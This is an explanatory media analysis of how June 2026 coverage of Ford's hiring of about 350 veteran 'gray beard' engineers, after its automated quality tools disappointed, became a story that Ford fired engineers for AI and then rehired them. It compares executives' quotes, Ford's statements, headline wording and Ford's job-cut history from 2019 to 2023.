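# How news coverage turned Ford's hiring of veteran engineers into an AI-layoff reversal

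## What Ford announced in June 2026 and the two versions that followed

In June 2026 Ford told reporters that it had relied too much on automated tools, some of them based on artificial intelligence (AI), to ensure vehicle quality. Its executives said the company had added about 350 experienced engineers over roughly three years. These engineers, whom Ford insiders call "gray beards", review designs, teach younger staff and help correct the tools. Within a day some news sites published a different story, in which Ford had fired engineers, given their work to AI and then hired them back.

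The second version was easy to read as a lesson about AI. mitú, a US outlet for Latino readers, called the episode a better cautionary tale about AI than anything Silicon Valley had published in five years. Tom's Guide, in *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, compared Ford with Klarna, the payments company that went back to hiring people for customer service after its chief executive had said a chatbot was doing the work of 700 people. Whether that comparison is fair depends on a few facts, and the two versions differ on nearly all of them.

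### From the press call to the July articles

Ford's executives spoke on Wednesday 24 June. mitú placed their remarks at a press briefing that day. *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers as AI Falls Short* (sitzkrieg, 2026), a post on the link-sharing site Drudge Retort, quoted a passage in which Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, talks to reporters "on a call Wednesday". Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, also spoke to the press.

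Ford executives were explaining to reporters how the company had come first among mass-market brands in the Initial Quality Study (IQS) for the first time since 2010. The research firm JD Power was about to publish the study, a yearly US survey that counts the problems people report in their first 90 days with a new vehicle. It scores each brand in problems per 100 vehicles (PP100), where lower is better.

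According to JD Power (2026), the 2026 edition drew on 78,514 buyers and lessees, along with repair records from dealers. A "problem" in the IQS need not be a defect. The biggest single contributor to that year's improvement across the industry was cupholders, which carmakers had made easier to reach and able to hold more sizes of cup. JD Power's *U.S. Initial Quality Study (IQS)* page lists 23 June for the annual results and 25 June for the press release. The call was on 24 June, so Ford very probably knew its result by then. Poon's admission about AI therefore described the earlier problems in a story of improvement that Ford had good reason to tell.

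JD Power released the ranking on Thursday 25 June. The same day, Ford (2026) posted its own account of the win, which listed the hiring of "roughly 300 veteran engineers" as one of several causes, along with a 2023 reorganization, earlier work with suppliers and heavier software testing. Ford did not mention engineers losing their jobs to AI or being rehired.

The news coverage began that Thursday too. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of news about harm from AI. Its entry *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026) lists articles by Bloomberg, The Verge and Business Insider under 25 June. These are among the first reports, meaning articles published that day or in the days after by outlets that were on Ford's call or had their own statement from the company. A retelling is an article based mainly on another outlet's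 report. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), published on 26 June, is an early retelling that credits The Verge with the news.

The story of the firings grew quickly. The OECD's list also includes, under 25 June, a Gadget Review piece headlined "Ford Fired Its Best Engineers, Let AI Take Over, Then Brought Them Back". On 26 June the technology site Neowin ran a headline in which Ford's executives confess to having "replaced human engineers with AI". By about the end of the month, the Middle Eastern news site Al Bawaba had published the plainest version of the claim, *Ford re-hires fired engineers after AI fails to meet expectations* (2026).

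More careful articles kept appearing alongside these. On 29 June *Fortune* published Rogelberg's *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (2026), which included statements Ford gave directly to the magazine. The trade magazine *Assembly* and the business site Quartz covered the hiring the same day, and the local television station FOX 2 Detroit did so on 1 July. On 2 July the car site Motor1 added a statement from Ford to Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, which was based on Bloomberg's article.

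Bradley's *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (2026), on the technology site BGR, and Black Enterprise's *AI Fails To Rise To The Occasion* (2026) both came out on 6 July, twelve days after the call. Both retellings are based on the June remarks and contain no new announcement by Ford. Black Enterprise took the remarks from the BBC, and Bradley took them at least partly from Bloomberg.

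The web address Bradley links to for Bloomberg's report contains the date 25 June 2026, and the OECD lists the report under the same day. The report is easy to misdate because Bradley cites it without a date in a July article, and Rosenholtz calls it "new" on a page with a July time stamp.

### The two versions

In the version closest to what the executives told reporters, Ford had relied on automated quality tools that disappointed, in part because many of its most experienced engineers had left before anyone put their knowledge into the tools. Over about three years, Ford hired about 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees and others from its suppliers. It kept the AI tools and had the engineers improve them.

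In the layoff version, Ford dismissed engineers or inspectors to replace them with AI, quality fell, and Ford soon had to rehire the same people.

Both versions include Poon's admission, a figure in the low hundreds and the return of at least some former staff, so a reader could easily mistake the layoff version for a blunter account of the same events. The wording of the first reports did little to prevent that. The Verge wrote in its headline that Ford "had to hire back former engineers", and Business Insider wrote in its own that the company "needed to rehire veteran engineers". Neither headline mentions a job loss, but people mostly take "hire back" to mean that someone was fired first.

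Some articles fall between the two versions. The Next Web reported that Ford had "rehired, newly hired, or promoted" the 350, the most exact wording in any of the early retellings. But it wrote in its headline that Ford had to rehire all of them, and it described them as working on the systems that Ford had meant to replace them with.

### Where they disagree

The versions part on five points.

1. Whether Ford dismissed anyone. Al Bawaba wrote of "fired engineers". Moore (2026), in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*, the article in *Assembly*, has Poon saying that many of the most experienced engineers "retired or left".

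2. Whether AI was the reason. A carmaker can cut staff because money is short and install AI in the same years, without the one having caused the other. The layoff version needs the causal link. Poon, according to The Next Web, was vague about why the workers had gone.

3. How fast the hiring came. In Bradley's headline Ford hired its people back "pretty quickly", whereas Rogelberg reported that the hiring took three years. The order of events changes along with the speed. Bradley dates Ford's "broad transition to AI" to an earnings call about the third quarter of 2025. Three years before June 2026 is the middle of 2023, so much of the hiring probably came before that call and cannot have been a reaction to it.

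4. Who the people were. In the layoff version they are the same people whom Ford had let go. In Rogelberg's account only some had worked for Ford before. Outlets also disagreed about whether they were engineers or inspectors.

5. How many there were. Ford itself has used both "roughly 300" and "more than 350" for the people it added. For the people it supposedly dismissed, the layoff version tends to borrow the same number. Tom's Guide had AI replacing "hundreds of engineers" in its headline, yet the only count of Ford staff in the article is the 300-odd whom the company took on.

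An article can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Ford could have dismissed engineers for reasons unrelated to AI. It could also have rehired people who had retired voluntarily, which would make "rehired" accurate but not "fired".

### Inspectors and technical specialists

Strictly speaking, a quality inspector checks parts or vehicles for defects after they are made. The job is usually in a plant.

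The engineers Ford was talking about do most of their work earlier, while parts are still being designed. Ford calls them technical specialists and describes them as internal auditors, free from daily production schedules, who run mandatory weekly design reviews to find ways a part could fail. They also mentor newer engineers and, as Moore reported, improve the data Ford uses to train its AI tools.

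Many outlets nonetheless called them inspectors, including Bloomberg in its headline, "Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors After AI Fell Short". Bradley used both "engineers" and "quality inspectors" for the same 350 people within one paragraph. AfroTech, retelling the BBC's report, wrote that Ford was rehiring "veteran" quality inspectors with "decades of design" experience, applying Ford's description of its design engineers to a different job.

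The difference between inspectors and engineers matters because Ford also uses AI for inspection. Its Mobile AI Vision System (MAIVS) uses ordinary smartphones mounted along the assembly line to do inspectors' work, such as checking hose and electrical connections, and alerts the operator when something looks wrong. A reader who learns that Ford has been rehiring inspectors because AI fell short will naturally assume that cameras replaced people on the line and that those people are now returning, when the engineers in fact spend their week reviewing designs.

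### Ways of leaving a company

The layoff version also depends on words for how people stop working somewhere, and newspapers use these loosely.

In a layoff, the employer ends a job for business reasons, such as weak sales or a reorganization, rather than the worker's conduct or performance. In the American car industry, the word can also mean a temporary stoppage, after which the company calls people back. Firing, strictly, is dismissal for conduct or poor performance, though headline writers also use "fired" for layoffs. In a buyout, the employer offers workers money to leave. Buyouts are harder to classify because workers accept them voluntarily, but the company offers them to reduce staff. Retirement may be a free choice at the end of a career, or it may come with a buyout.

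Most of the careful articles used the word "left", which covers all of these as well as the engineer who resigned for a better job elsewhere. Quartz (2026), citing the BBC, wrote that many of the most experienced engineers "had left Ford before their knowledge could be used". That sentence could describe either a mass layoff or a wave of retirements.

"Rehire" and "replace" are no more precise. Engineers who come back on a new contract are rehires whether they retired or were laid off. A company that lets software do a retired engineer's work has in a sense replaced that person with a machine without pushing anyone out, but it is easy to misread "replaced" as "dismissed."

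### The parts of a web article

A news article on the web has several short texts, and readers often see one without the others. The headline is at the top of the page. The page title, which can differ from the headline, appears in the browser tab and often serves as the link in search results. The search description is a sentence or two in the page's code that search engines may display under the link and social networks may show in a preview. A reader may see only this description while scrolling past the link, or open the article without ever seeing it.

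An article's headline, page title, search description and body can make claims of different strength about the same event. In the body of the BGR article, Bradley wrote that Ford had "attempted to replace a number of its human engineers with AI". The headline and page title say Ford "replaced" them, and the search description says it "fired many of its engineers in favor of using AI". The body does not mention Ford firing anyone.

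FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* (2026) has the headline "Engineers hired after reported layoffs", where "reported" at least shows that the station was relying on others. Its page title, "Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs", omits "reported" and presents AI as the cause of the layoffs.

The writer of an article is not always responsible for all of this. BGR's page code lists a headline approver and a person who pitched the story, and neither is Bradley.

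## What Ford's executives said and how the first reporters wrote it up

Nearly everything in the June articles, careful or not, comes from about twenty sentences by Charles Poon, Kumar Galhotra and Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley. The account here of what Bloomberg and Business Insider reported, and of most of The Verge's *Ford had to hire back former engineers to fix mistakes*, is based on what other outlets quoted or summarized.

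### Poon on design requirements

In the remark that made the news, Poon said Ford had "mistakenly" thought that "just introducing artificial intelligence" and giving it the company's design requirements would produce a high-quality product.

A design requirement states in writing what a part must do and withstand, such as the pressure and temperature a coolant hose has to survive. An engineer who has worked on several generations of the same vehicle may also know that the hose tends to rub against a certain bracket, although nobody wrote that down. Software that relies only on the document will approve a design with the hose against the bracket. Poon seems to have had this kind of failure in mind, since he also said that AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it".

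So he was talking about vehicle design, and his remark has no obvious connection with cameras that check finished parts in a factory. In the published quotations, he does not name the AI tools, the vehicles they were used on or the people who decided to trust them, and he gives no date more specific than "prior years".

Reporters quoted his words differently. Bloomberg and Business Insider wrote that Ford was "ingesting" its design requirements, while The Verge wrote "adjusting". FOX 2 Detroit printed both versions in one article without comment. "Adjusting" would mean that Ford had changed its requirements, which is a different mistake from feeding them to AI and expecting too much of it. "Ingesting" is very probably right, because two newsrooms heard it and it fits what Poon said about training. "Adjusting" seems to come from The Verge alone. TechSpot, a technology news site, also uses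 it but credits The Verge for the quotation.

Poon also admitted that Ford "didn't pay as much attention as we should have" to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers, whom he described as people who had been with the company through many product cycles. He did not say in that remark that Ford had dismissed any of them or that any had left. A company can neglect its experts without dismissing them, by leaving them out of decisions or never asking them to write down what they know, and some may then leave voluntarily.

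Poon also said that experienced people had left, which matters more to the layoff version of the story than anything else he said. The outlets mostly paraphrased this remark. Boing Boing's *Ford rehires hundreds of "graybeard" engineers after AI shortcomings* (2026), a blog post that links to Bloomberg's article, quotes only one word of it, saying the workers left before their knowledge was "captured". TechSpot, following The Verge, says engineers "left the company" with much of their knowledge undocumented. Only Moore mentions retirement, with the phrase "retired or left". It is hard to tell whether Poon mentioned retirement and the others omitted it, or whether Moore added it as the most likely reason for a veteran engineer to leave.

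Poon's other comments to reporters were about doing more with automation. According to TechSpot, Ford had often found software defects late in development. It set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 AI-driven tests, which engineers can quickly rerun after a late change. Poon praised these tests for being "highly automated". He complained about what Ford had put into its AI tools and whom it had failed to consult, but he gave no sign of wanting fewer tools.

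### Galhotra on automated quality systems

Galhotra's account was broader than Poon's. Brian Solis, a business writer who credits Bloomberg, quotes him as saying that Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. "Automated" doesn't necessarily mean AI, and a "quality system" could be anything from software that checks a drawing to a camera over the assembly line. Galhotra's wording supported the reading that the story was about factory inspection more than anything Poon said.

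Most readers will also take the sentence to imply that Ford, in relying more on machines, relied less on people. Galhotra may have meant that, but he did not say that anyone lost a job as a result.

His next remark, "We brought back technical specialists", comes closest to the layoff version. The reporters who wrote "hire back" and "rehire" were therefore following the chief operating officer's own wording. But the phrase can mean either that particular people came back or that Ford restored a kind of job it had let lapse and filled it with whoever was suitable. Since some of the 350 came from suppliers, the first meaning cannot be true of all of them.

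Galhotra was clearer about timing, saying the specialists do their work "before a part ever reaches the plant floor". He described the change as a move from a "find-and-fix mentality" toward preventing problems, which agrees with Poon's account of a weakness in design.

### Farley in June and July

Farley gave AI a smaller role than either of his colleagues did. According to Rogelberg, he told Bloomberg TV that Ford's "AI tools for vision systems" had helped, but that the improvement came most of all from the "old-fashioned hard work of our team members".

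Farley also said, in Rogelberg's fuller quotation, that falling warranty and recall costs were contributing "literally hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" to Ford's finances. Rosenholtz attached the same words to "the rehired engineers", which turned a remark about the whole quality effort into an estimate of what 350 people contributed. Farley may well believe that the engineers deserve much of the credit, but he did not attribute that figure to them.

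Many of the articles also quote a remark Farley had made the year before, unrelated to the call, that AI "is going to replace literally half of all white-collar workers". The Next Web, Rosenholtz and Boing Boing all set this forecast beside the news about the engineers, where readers could easily take it for a motive. It shows that Ford's chief executive expected AI to displace office workers on a large scale, but it was a prediction about the United States and did not describe anything Ford had done to its own engineers.

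On 12 July Farley returned to the subject in an interview with the Detroit News. In *Q&A*, Noble (2026) asked him how it had become clear that Ford needed to hire hundreds of "gray beards". The layoff version had been circulating for more than two weeks by then, but she did not mention it in her question, and Farley did not bring up dismissals.

He answered that the whole industry lacked "specific know-how that technology cannot substitute". His main example was low-pressure casting, in which gas pressure pushes molten metal up into a mold. He compared Ford with Japanese and South Korean carmakers, which can draw on strong engineering and supplier networks at home. Then he said, "This is not a PR headline of technology replaces humans."

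That sentence may be a reply to the coverage, but it is weak evidence that Farley was denying the story that Ford replaced engineers with software. He could have been rejecting only the general idea that software can do an engineer's job, and his next words ("It's not that simple") fit either reading. The newspaper had also edited and condensed the interview.

His examples are also a little odd. The two skills he named, low-pressure casting and preventive maintenance, belong to factories and suppliers, whereas the technical specialists spend their time reviewing designs. He was either thinking of a larger group than the 350 or had moved on to a different shortage. He did not really explain how Ford found out that it needed the specialists.

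He also still seemed to support using AI, calling the tools necessary but not sufficient. He told Noble that he personally tracks how many tokens (the units in which language models process text) each part of the company uses. Some plants south of the US border use 10 to 100 times as many as some of Ford's other North American plants, and he sees a correlation between heavy use and good quality.

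### The missing reason

No one quoted here says that Ford dismissed anyone to make way for AI, but a reader could easily infer it. According to the quotations, Ford expected AI to deliver quality by itself, and its experienced engineers left before anyone had recorded what they knew. Ford relied more on automation, was disappointed with the results, and "brought back" specialists. The quotations don't explain why the engineers left, and they are as consistent with layoffs as with retirement.

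Poon's vagueness about the reason, which The Next Web noted, only weakly supports the layoff version. Executives explaining a first place in a quality ranking are reluctant to discuss past job cuts, but they would have been just as brief about a wave of retirements they had failed to plan for.

The remarks support a milder claim, that Ford expected AI to make up for expertise the company was neglecting and partly losing. Someone could fairly call that an attempt to replace engineers with AI, if "replace" doesn't have to mean dismissing them.

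### The first reports compared

The Verge, Business Insider, *Fortune* and Bloomberg published the four most influential first reports. The reports differ on how the veterans had left, whom Ford hired and how long the hiring took.

| First report | How the veterans had left | Whom Ford hired | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge, partly through TechSpot and The Next Web | They "left"; no reason given | More than 350 engineers, some hired, some promoted, some former employees | None in either summary |
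| Business Insider, through Pickup Truck Talk | No mention in the summary | About 350 specialists whom Ford "brought back" | None given for the hiring |
| *Fortune* (Rogelberg) | No mention | 350 engineers, both former employees and supplier staff | Three years |
| Bloomberg, through Boing Boing, Rosenholtz and Kavermann | They left before Ford had "captured" their knowledge | About 350, including former employees and supplier staff | Three years |

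The Business Insider row is based on *Wait, What?* (2026), an article on Pickup Truck Talk, a site for truck buyers. The three-year period in the Bloomberg row comes from Kavermann's *Ford moves to rehire veteran engineers after AI falls short on quality*, on the New Zealand site CarExpert.

No row mentions a dismissal. Rogelberg's *Fortune* article does not discuss departures, so someone who read only that article would not learn that Ford had lost experienced people. The article also has a note that *Fortune* updated it with context from a Ford representative, which makes it the fullest source for Ford's view but a less useful check on it.

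The Verge's article seems to have been more exact than its headline about whom Ford hired. The Verge wrote in the opening lines that Ford was "sometimes bringing back former employees", but the headline left out "sometimes". The article very probably mentioned promotions too, since The Next Web and TechSpot both relied on it and both include them. So does AInauten News' *Ford had to hire back former engineers to fix mistakes* (2026), a short digest that lists only The Verge as a source. Engineers whom Ford promoted had never left, so they could not have been rehired. Ford later told Motor1 much the same, that the specialists came through promotions or as new talent.

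It is unknown how many of the 350 engineers had worked at Ford before. Rosenholtz, drawing on Bloomberg, wrote that "some" had. Kavermann wrote that "many" were former employees or supplier specialists, without separating the two groups. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* describes them as "new or rehires" in the text, although its headline calls all 350 rehires. Most of this wording would fit either 20 or 200 returning engineers. The layoff version requires a number closer to 200, and it also requires that those engineers left Ford against their will, which none of these articles reports.

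Ford hired the engineers over three years, at a rate of about ten a month in a company that employs about 169,000. That looks like a recruitment program. A reader who does not know the period will more likely picture a company that turned off its AI and started rehiring the people it had let go. TechSpot and The Next Web, which both worked from The Verge, do not mention the period, so perhaps The Verge did not either.

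### Cameras, robots and inspectors

The first reports were less precise about which technology had disappointed Ford. The Verge wrote of automated systems "in production and design" and of experienced technicians correcting errors by "the company's robots". Poon's published remarks don't mention robots. Moore stayed closer to what Poon said, writing that Ford had expected AI to get good results from existing design requirements.

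The first reports that discussed the factory cameras presented them as a success. Business Insider's article covered both MAIVS, the smartphone cameras on the line, and AiTriz, a video-based AI system that spots assembly errors as they happen. The OECD monitor's automated note on that article describes both as parts of a successful quality strategy. Ford cited the smartphone cameras to *Fortune* as an example of AI working well, with more than 1,000 of them in 33 plants.

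The conclusion was still easy to reach, and the retellings are only partly to blame for it. Bloomberg used "inspectors" in its headline on the first day. A second version on Bloomberg Law, which the OECD lists under the same date, had a stronger headline: "Ford AI Hiccups Push Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Inspectors". A reader could easily infer from that headline alone that Ford had fired the inspectors.

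That day, the business magazine *Inc.* wrote in its headline that Ford "had to hire more humans" after a miscalculation about AI. This wording is just as unflattering to Ford, but it does not suggest that the people hired had worked there before.

### The limits of a press call

Ford's executives almost certainly blamed part of the company's quality trouble on too much faith in automated tools. Several outlets reported Poon's admission on the press call in almost the same words, and Ford did not retract it, though it was still sending out statements a week later. The exact wording is less certain, given the confusion over "ingesting" and "adjusting".

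The reports are much weaker evidence of what had happened inside Ford years earlier. Most of the articles saying that engineers "left" rely on what Poon said on one occasion, so they don't independently confirm it. He and Galhotra also had an interest in how the past looked. Galhotra has run the combined engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality organization since 2023, so if "prior years" means the years before that, the admission is mainly about other people's decisions and makes the recovery look better.

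Ford's job-cut announcements and employment figures could provide more evidence about the departures, and so could the engineers. Rogelberg, Moore and TechSpot quote Ford's executives or representatives, but none quotes any of the 350 engineers. Accounts from a few returning engineers of how they came to leave would do more to settle the matter than more articles about the call.

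## Ford's written statements and the figures of 300 and 350

Ford also described the engineers in a press release and in a short statement it gave to at least two newsrooms. It was more guarded in writing than its executives had been on the call. It did not repeat Poon's "mistakenly" in either text or mention that experienced engineers had left.

### From "hired" to "added"

Ford (2026) wrote in its press release of 25 June that it had "hired roughly 300 veteran engineers" in Vehicle Engineering. It described the hiring as part of a "significant talent refresh", during which it also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing. Ford wrote that it hired the engineers because leaders "saw an opportunity" to bring specialized expertise into the design phase early.

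The release does not mention AI, so someone who read only the release would have had no reason to connect AI with the 300 engineers. In the web version of the same text, Ford mentions AI only to say that it is giving plant workers AI vision systems.

Ford linked the hiring to AI in its written statement to *Fortune*, which Rogelberg quoted in her article of 29 June. The spokesperson told her that AI is "only as good as the people using it" and that "That's why we have hired more than 350 experienced tech specialists". The first part resembles Poon's earlier remark that AI is only as good as the information used to train it. But Poon was admitting a fault in what Ford fed into its tools, while the written statement is closer to general advice about software.

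FOX 2 Detroit also quoted Ford on 1 July. The quotation matches the press release word for word, including "roughly 300", so the station probably had no separate statement. Its article is therefore not evidence that Ford returned to the lower figure after giving *Fortune* the higher one.

Rosenholtz added the longest version of Ford's statement to his Motor1 article on 2 July. In it, Ford starts with the 2023 reorganization, then calls AI one of "a number of tools", and only then discusses the specialists. Much of the rest matches what *Fortune* printed, but "That's why we have hired" has become "This is one reason why we have added through internal promotions or new talent".

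In the Motor1 wording, the shortcomings of AI have become one reason among several, and "hired" has become "added", which changes what the 350 counts. Promoting an engineer to specialist adds a specialist but not an employee. In the *Fortune* wording, more than 350 people joined Ford, while in the Motor1 wording an unknown share of them already worked there.

Ford does not mention returning employees in the Motor1 statement. "New talent" would be an odd name for someone who had already spent 25 years at the company, although a personnel department might count anyone on a new contract as new. Ford may have left out the returners because the word "rehired" had become embarrassing in headlines, or because it wanted to correct the impression that all 350 had come back. Galhotra had said "We brought back technical specialists" eight days earlier, and the omission does not contradict that.

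The two statements may also have come in the opposite order, since *Fortune* did not date the material from Ford that it added to its article. If so, Ford went from the exact wording to the loose one, and the difference looks more like carelessness than a retreat.

### Who the 350 were

The fullest description of the group comes from The Verge, as relayed by other outlets. *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars* (2026), an article on the car news site Carscoops, reports that Ford needed to "hire, promote, and bring back" more than 350 engineers. GoAuto, an Australian motoring site, uses the same three verbs in a different order. Including the reports based on Bloomberg and Ford's own statements, there are four groups.

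| Group | In Ford's written statements | In news reports |
|---|---|---|
| Former Ford employees | Not mentioned | Rogelberg; Rosenholtz, from Bloomberg; Carscoops, from The Verge |
| People from suppliers | Not mentioned | Rogelberg; CarExpert, from Bloomberg |
| Other outside recruits | Perhaps included in "new talent" | The Next Web ("newly hired") |
| Promoted Ford staff | "Internal promotions" | Carscoops, from The Verge; The Next Web; GoAuto |

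The evidence for other outside recruits is the weakest. "Newly hired" and "new talent" could both refer to the people from suppliers, and no outlet describes a recruit from, say, a rival carmaker or an aerospace company.

Two of the accounts conflict if taken literally. Rogelberg writes that the 350 were "made up of both former Ford employees and workers from suppliers", which excludes promoted staff. Ford's statement to Motor1 allows for promoted staff but doesn't clearly include former employees. Both are probably incomplete. The Verge's three verbs cover everyone the other accounts mention, so its description is the safest to use.

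In many engineering companies, "technical specialist" is a rank for senior engineers who advance through expertise instead of managing people. If Ford uses the title that way, some of the 350 would be existing engineers promoted to a job with new duties.

The groups can also overlap, because suppliers often employ people who used to work for a carmaker. An engineer who left Ford for a seat supplier and later returned would be both a former employee and a recruit from a supplier. Ford has not published a breakdown, and it would have to decide how to count such people before it could.

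Some retellings are too certain about the mix of former Ford employees and other recruits. HRreview's *Ford rehires 350 engineers after AI fails to deliver*, an article on a British personnel-management site, says that "many" of the recruits are former Ford employees and others came from suppliers, but cites no source for this. CarExpert and Rosenholtz, who both credit Bloomberg, do not go that far, and HRreview's claim may well be a loose paraphrase of the Bloomberg report.

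### Design reviews, mentoring and AI tools

The weekly design review is the best-documented aspect of the job. In such a review, the engineers responsible for a part typically show their drawings and test results to colleagues not responsible for it, who look for ways it could fail.

Ford mentions in the release that the veterans are free from daily production schedules. This matters because having to finish a part by Friday gives an engineer a reason to accept a doubtful design. Changes are also much cheaper before a part reaches the factory. An engineer can move a hose on a drawing in a few hours, but once the factory has its tools and the supplier has started making brackets, the same change can be very expensive and delay a launch.

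Ford also mentions mentoring in its written statements, but only in the phrase about working "alongside newer team members" and "teaching the next generation". Carscoops writes more bluntly that the younger engineers had been struggling to maintain quality.

Ford did not mention the third duty, improving the AI tools, in its written statements, which describe combining AI's "pattern recognition" with human experience. The information about that duty comes from the press call. FOX Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* quotes Poon as saying that Ford needed its tools to be "trained by the most experienced individuals".

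Reporters described this work in rather different ways. Rogelberg wrote that the specialists "reprogram" AI tools. Carscoops reported that they retrain the systems and improve how Ford collects data for them, and The Next Web reported that they rebuild the data pipelines, the software that gathers and prepares the training data. Few people who have spent their careers on suspension or cooling systems would write such software themselves. More likely, they tell the programmers which past failures the tool should learn from and point out its wrong answers. Ford has not described the work in enough detail to be sure, or said how much of a specialist's week it takes.

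"Inspector" is a poor name for a technical specialist, whose work includes questioning the specification that an inspector takes as given. If the specification puts a hose in a bad place, the hose can pass every inspection on the line and still wear through after two years.

Ford's written statements describe only one group, engineers, but Ford may have encouraged the mistake a little by calling them "internal auditors", since auditing sounds like inspection. Some outlets then reported two groups. Black Enterprise wrote that Ford had rehired "veteran engineers and quality inspectors", and GoAuto wrote of "engineers and quality specialists".

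### Where 300 and 350 come from

Both figures come from Ford. "Roughly 300" is in the press release, and the web version has it in both the main text and a list of questions and answers. "More than 350" is in the statement Ford gave to *Fortune* and Motor1. None of these texts includes the three-year period. Rogelberg, Quartz and CarExpert, which credits Bloomberg, all report it, so an executive very probably gave it on the call. FOX Business, which took its figure of "about 300" from Ford, wrote only "the last few years".

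The two figures almost certainly describe the same people. Ford's representative described the 350 to *Fortune* in the same terms as the release, citing the "hard-earned wisdom of decades of design", the internal auditors and the weekly reviews. But 350 is about 17% more than 300, and few people would round "more than 350" down to "roughly 300".

Ford has not explained the difference. It may have hired about 300 people and promoted about 50, which would fit the release ("hired") and the Motor1 statement ("added") but not the statement to *Fortune*, in which Ford said it "hired" all 350. The 300 may instead cover only Vehicle Engineering and the 350 the whole company, or the release may contain an older count. Ford was inconsistent about another number that day, giving its 2023 rank among mainstream brands as No. 15 in the main text of its web page and No. 16 in the questions and answers.

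According to Black Enterprise and AfroTech, the BBC reported "more than 300". AfroTech quotes the BBC's report together with the phrase about decades of design, so the BBC had probably seen the release or a report that quoted it. "More than 300" is consistent with 350. Rosenholtz used both figures in one article, with "over 300" under the headline and 350 in the text.

Black Enterprise kept "more than 300" in its text but dropped "more than" from its headline, where Ford "Rehires 300 Veteran Engineers". The headline is a less precise version of the BBC's figure, and a reader who has also seen 350 may think the outlets disagree about the facts. But this is hardly a serious error, since Ford itself published "roughly 300". Moore's "some 300" in *Assembly* was as close to the release as anyone's figure.

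Moore and Black Enterprise both wrote that Ford had "rehired" these people, but Ford had written "hired", and that change of verb is a bigger problem than the number.

### How many Ford rehired

The rate of about ten a month comes from dividing 350 people by 36 months, which gives 9.7. Ford's lower figure of 300 gives 8.3. These are averages, and no outlet gives yearly numbers, so Ford could have added most of the specialists soon after the 2023 reorganization or in the year before the press call. The averages also include promotions, so if the total was 350, Ford hired fewer than 9.7 people a month from outside.

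To get from the total to the number rehired, one would have to subtract the promoted staff and everyone from outside who had never worked for Ford:

returning employees = total − promotions − recruits new to Ford

Only the total of 350 is known. If Ford promoted 50 people and hired 150 who were new to the company, the other 150 were returning employees, or about four a month. If it instead hired 270 new people, only 30 returned, fewer than one a month. Both splits are consistent with what reporters wrote and with Ford's statement that it hired roughly 300.

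Nothing Ford has published supports "350 rehired", and the reports that describe the group contradict it. HRreview uses "rehires 350" in its headline but mentions the people from suppliers in its opening paragraph. The Next Web lists newly hired and promoted engineers separately, then refers two paragraphs later to "the 350 returning engineers".

The figure of 350 counts people who took up these jobs over three years. Ford has not said how many veteran engineers retired, resigned or lost their jobs in that time, so the figure doesn't show whether the company now has more or fewer experienced engineers than it had three years ago.

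## Whether Ford dismissed engineers to replace them with AI

Ford has cut thousands of salaried jobs since 2019, many of them held by engineers, so the layoff version of the story is right that engineers lost their jobs. One can test whether AI was the reason by comparing what Ford said at the time of each cut with what its AI tools were doing in those years.

### The job cuts from 2019 to 2025

In May 2019 Ford announced that by August it would cut about 7,000 white-collar jobs worldwide, a tenth of its salaried staff. It expected to save about $600 million a year by eliminating bureaucracy and having more people report to each manager, according to Michigan Public, a public radio broadcaster. About 2,300 of the jobs were in the United States. *Fortune* (2019) reported 800 "involuntary separations" there, so most of the American departures were probably buyouts. Jim Hackett, then chief executive,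 wanted to reduce the number of organizational layers from 14 to nine or fewer, which put managers' jobs at greater risk than those of the engineers who design parts.

The round of job cuts that best fits Charles Poon's remark about veterans leaving came in September 2020, when Ford wanted to cut 1,400 more US salaried jobs, most of them around its headquarters in Dearborn, Michigan. Ford offered incentives to workers who would be eligible to retire by the end of that year, according to the Associated Press' *Ford cutting 1,400 US salaried jobs with retirement offers* (2020). Such offers mostly reach people with long service. A spokesman said Ford might consider involuntary separations if too few accepted. Kumar Galhotra, who then ran Ford's business in the Americas, told employees about the offers nearly six years before he told reporters that Ford had "brought back" specialists. Some of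 the engineers who "left" may well have accepted these offers.

The largest later round in the United States came in August 2022, when Ford cut 2,000 salaried and 1,000 contract jobs. *Ford is cutting 3,000 jobs in bid to lower costs* (Krisher, 2022) quotes the email in which Farley and the executive chairman, Bill Ford, called the company's costs uncompetitive and described a shift toward electric vehicles. A spokesman said the cuts extended to Ford's large workforce of combustion-engine engineers. Farley had told investors that July, "We have skills that don't work anymore." The article quotes nothing from the email about AI, although the email's references to "eliminating work" and simplifying functions could be read to include automation.

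In February 2023 Ford announced that it would cut 3,800 jobs in Europe over three years, about 2,800 of them in engineering (The Detroit News, *Ford to cut 3,800 jobs in Europe amid shift to EV future*, 2023). Martin Sander, who led Ford's electric passenger-car business there, explained that cars without combustion engines need much less drivetrain work and that fewer global platforms require less engineering. Waldersee (2023), in *Ford to cut one in nine jobs in Europe in electric revamp*, reported that Ford intended to make the cuts through voluntary programs and concentrate its engineering expertise in the United States.

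That June, Ford began telling several hundred engineers and other salaried employees that it was eliminating their jobs. It had let go of about 200 contract workers the week before. Most of the cuts were in engineering, a spokesman said in Michigan Public's *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost*. Ford was again trying to lower its costs, which executives put at $7 billion above competitors', and to shift to electric vehicles. Farley had said that many employees lacked the right skills for that shift. Ford started adding the veteran engineers at about the same time, so it was probably dismissing some engineers while recruiting others.

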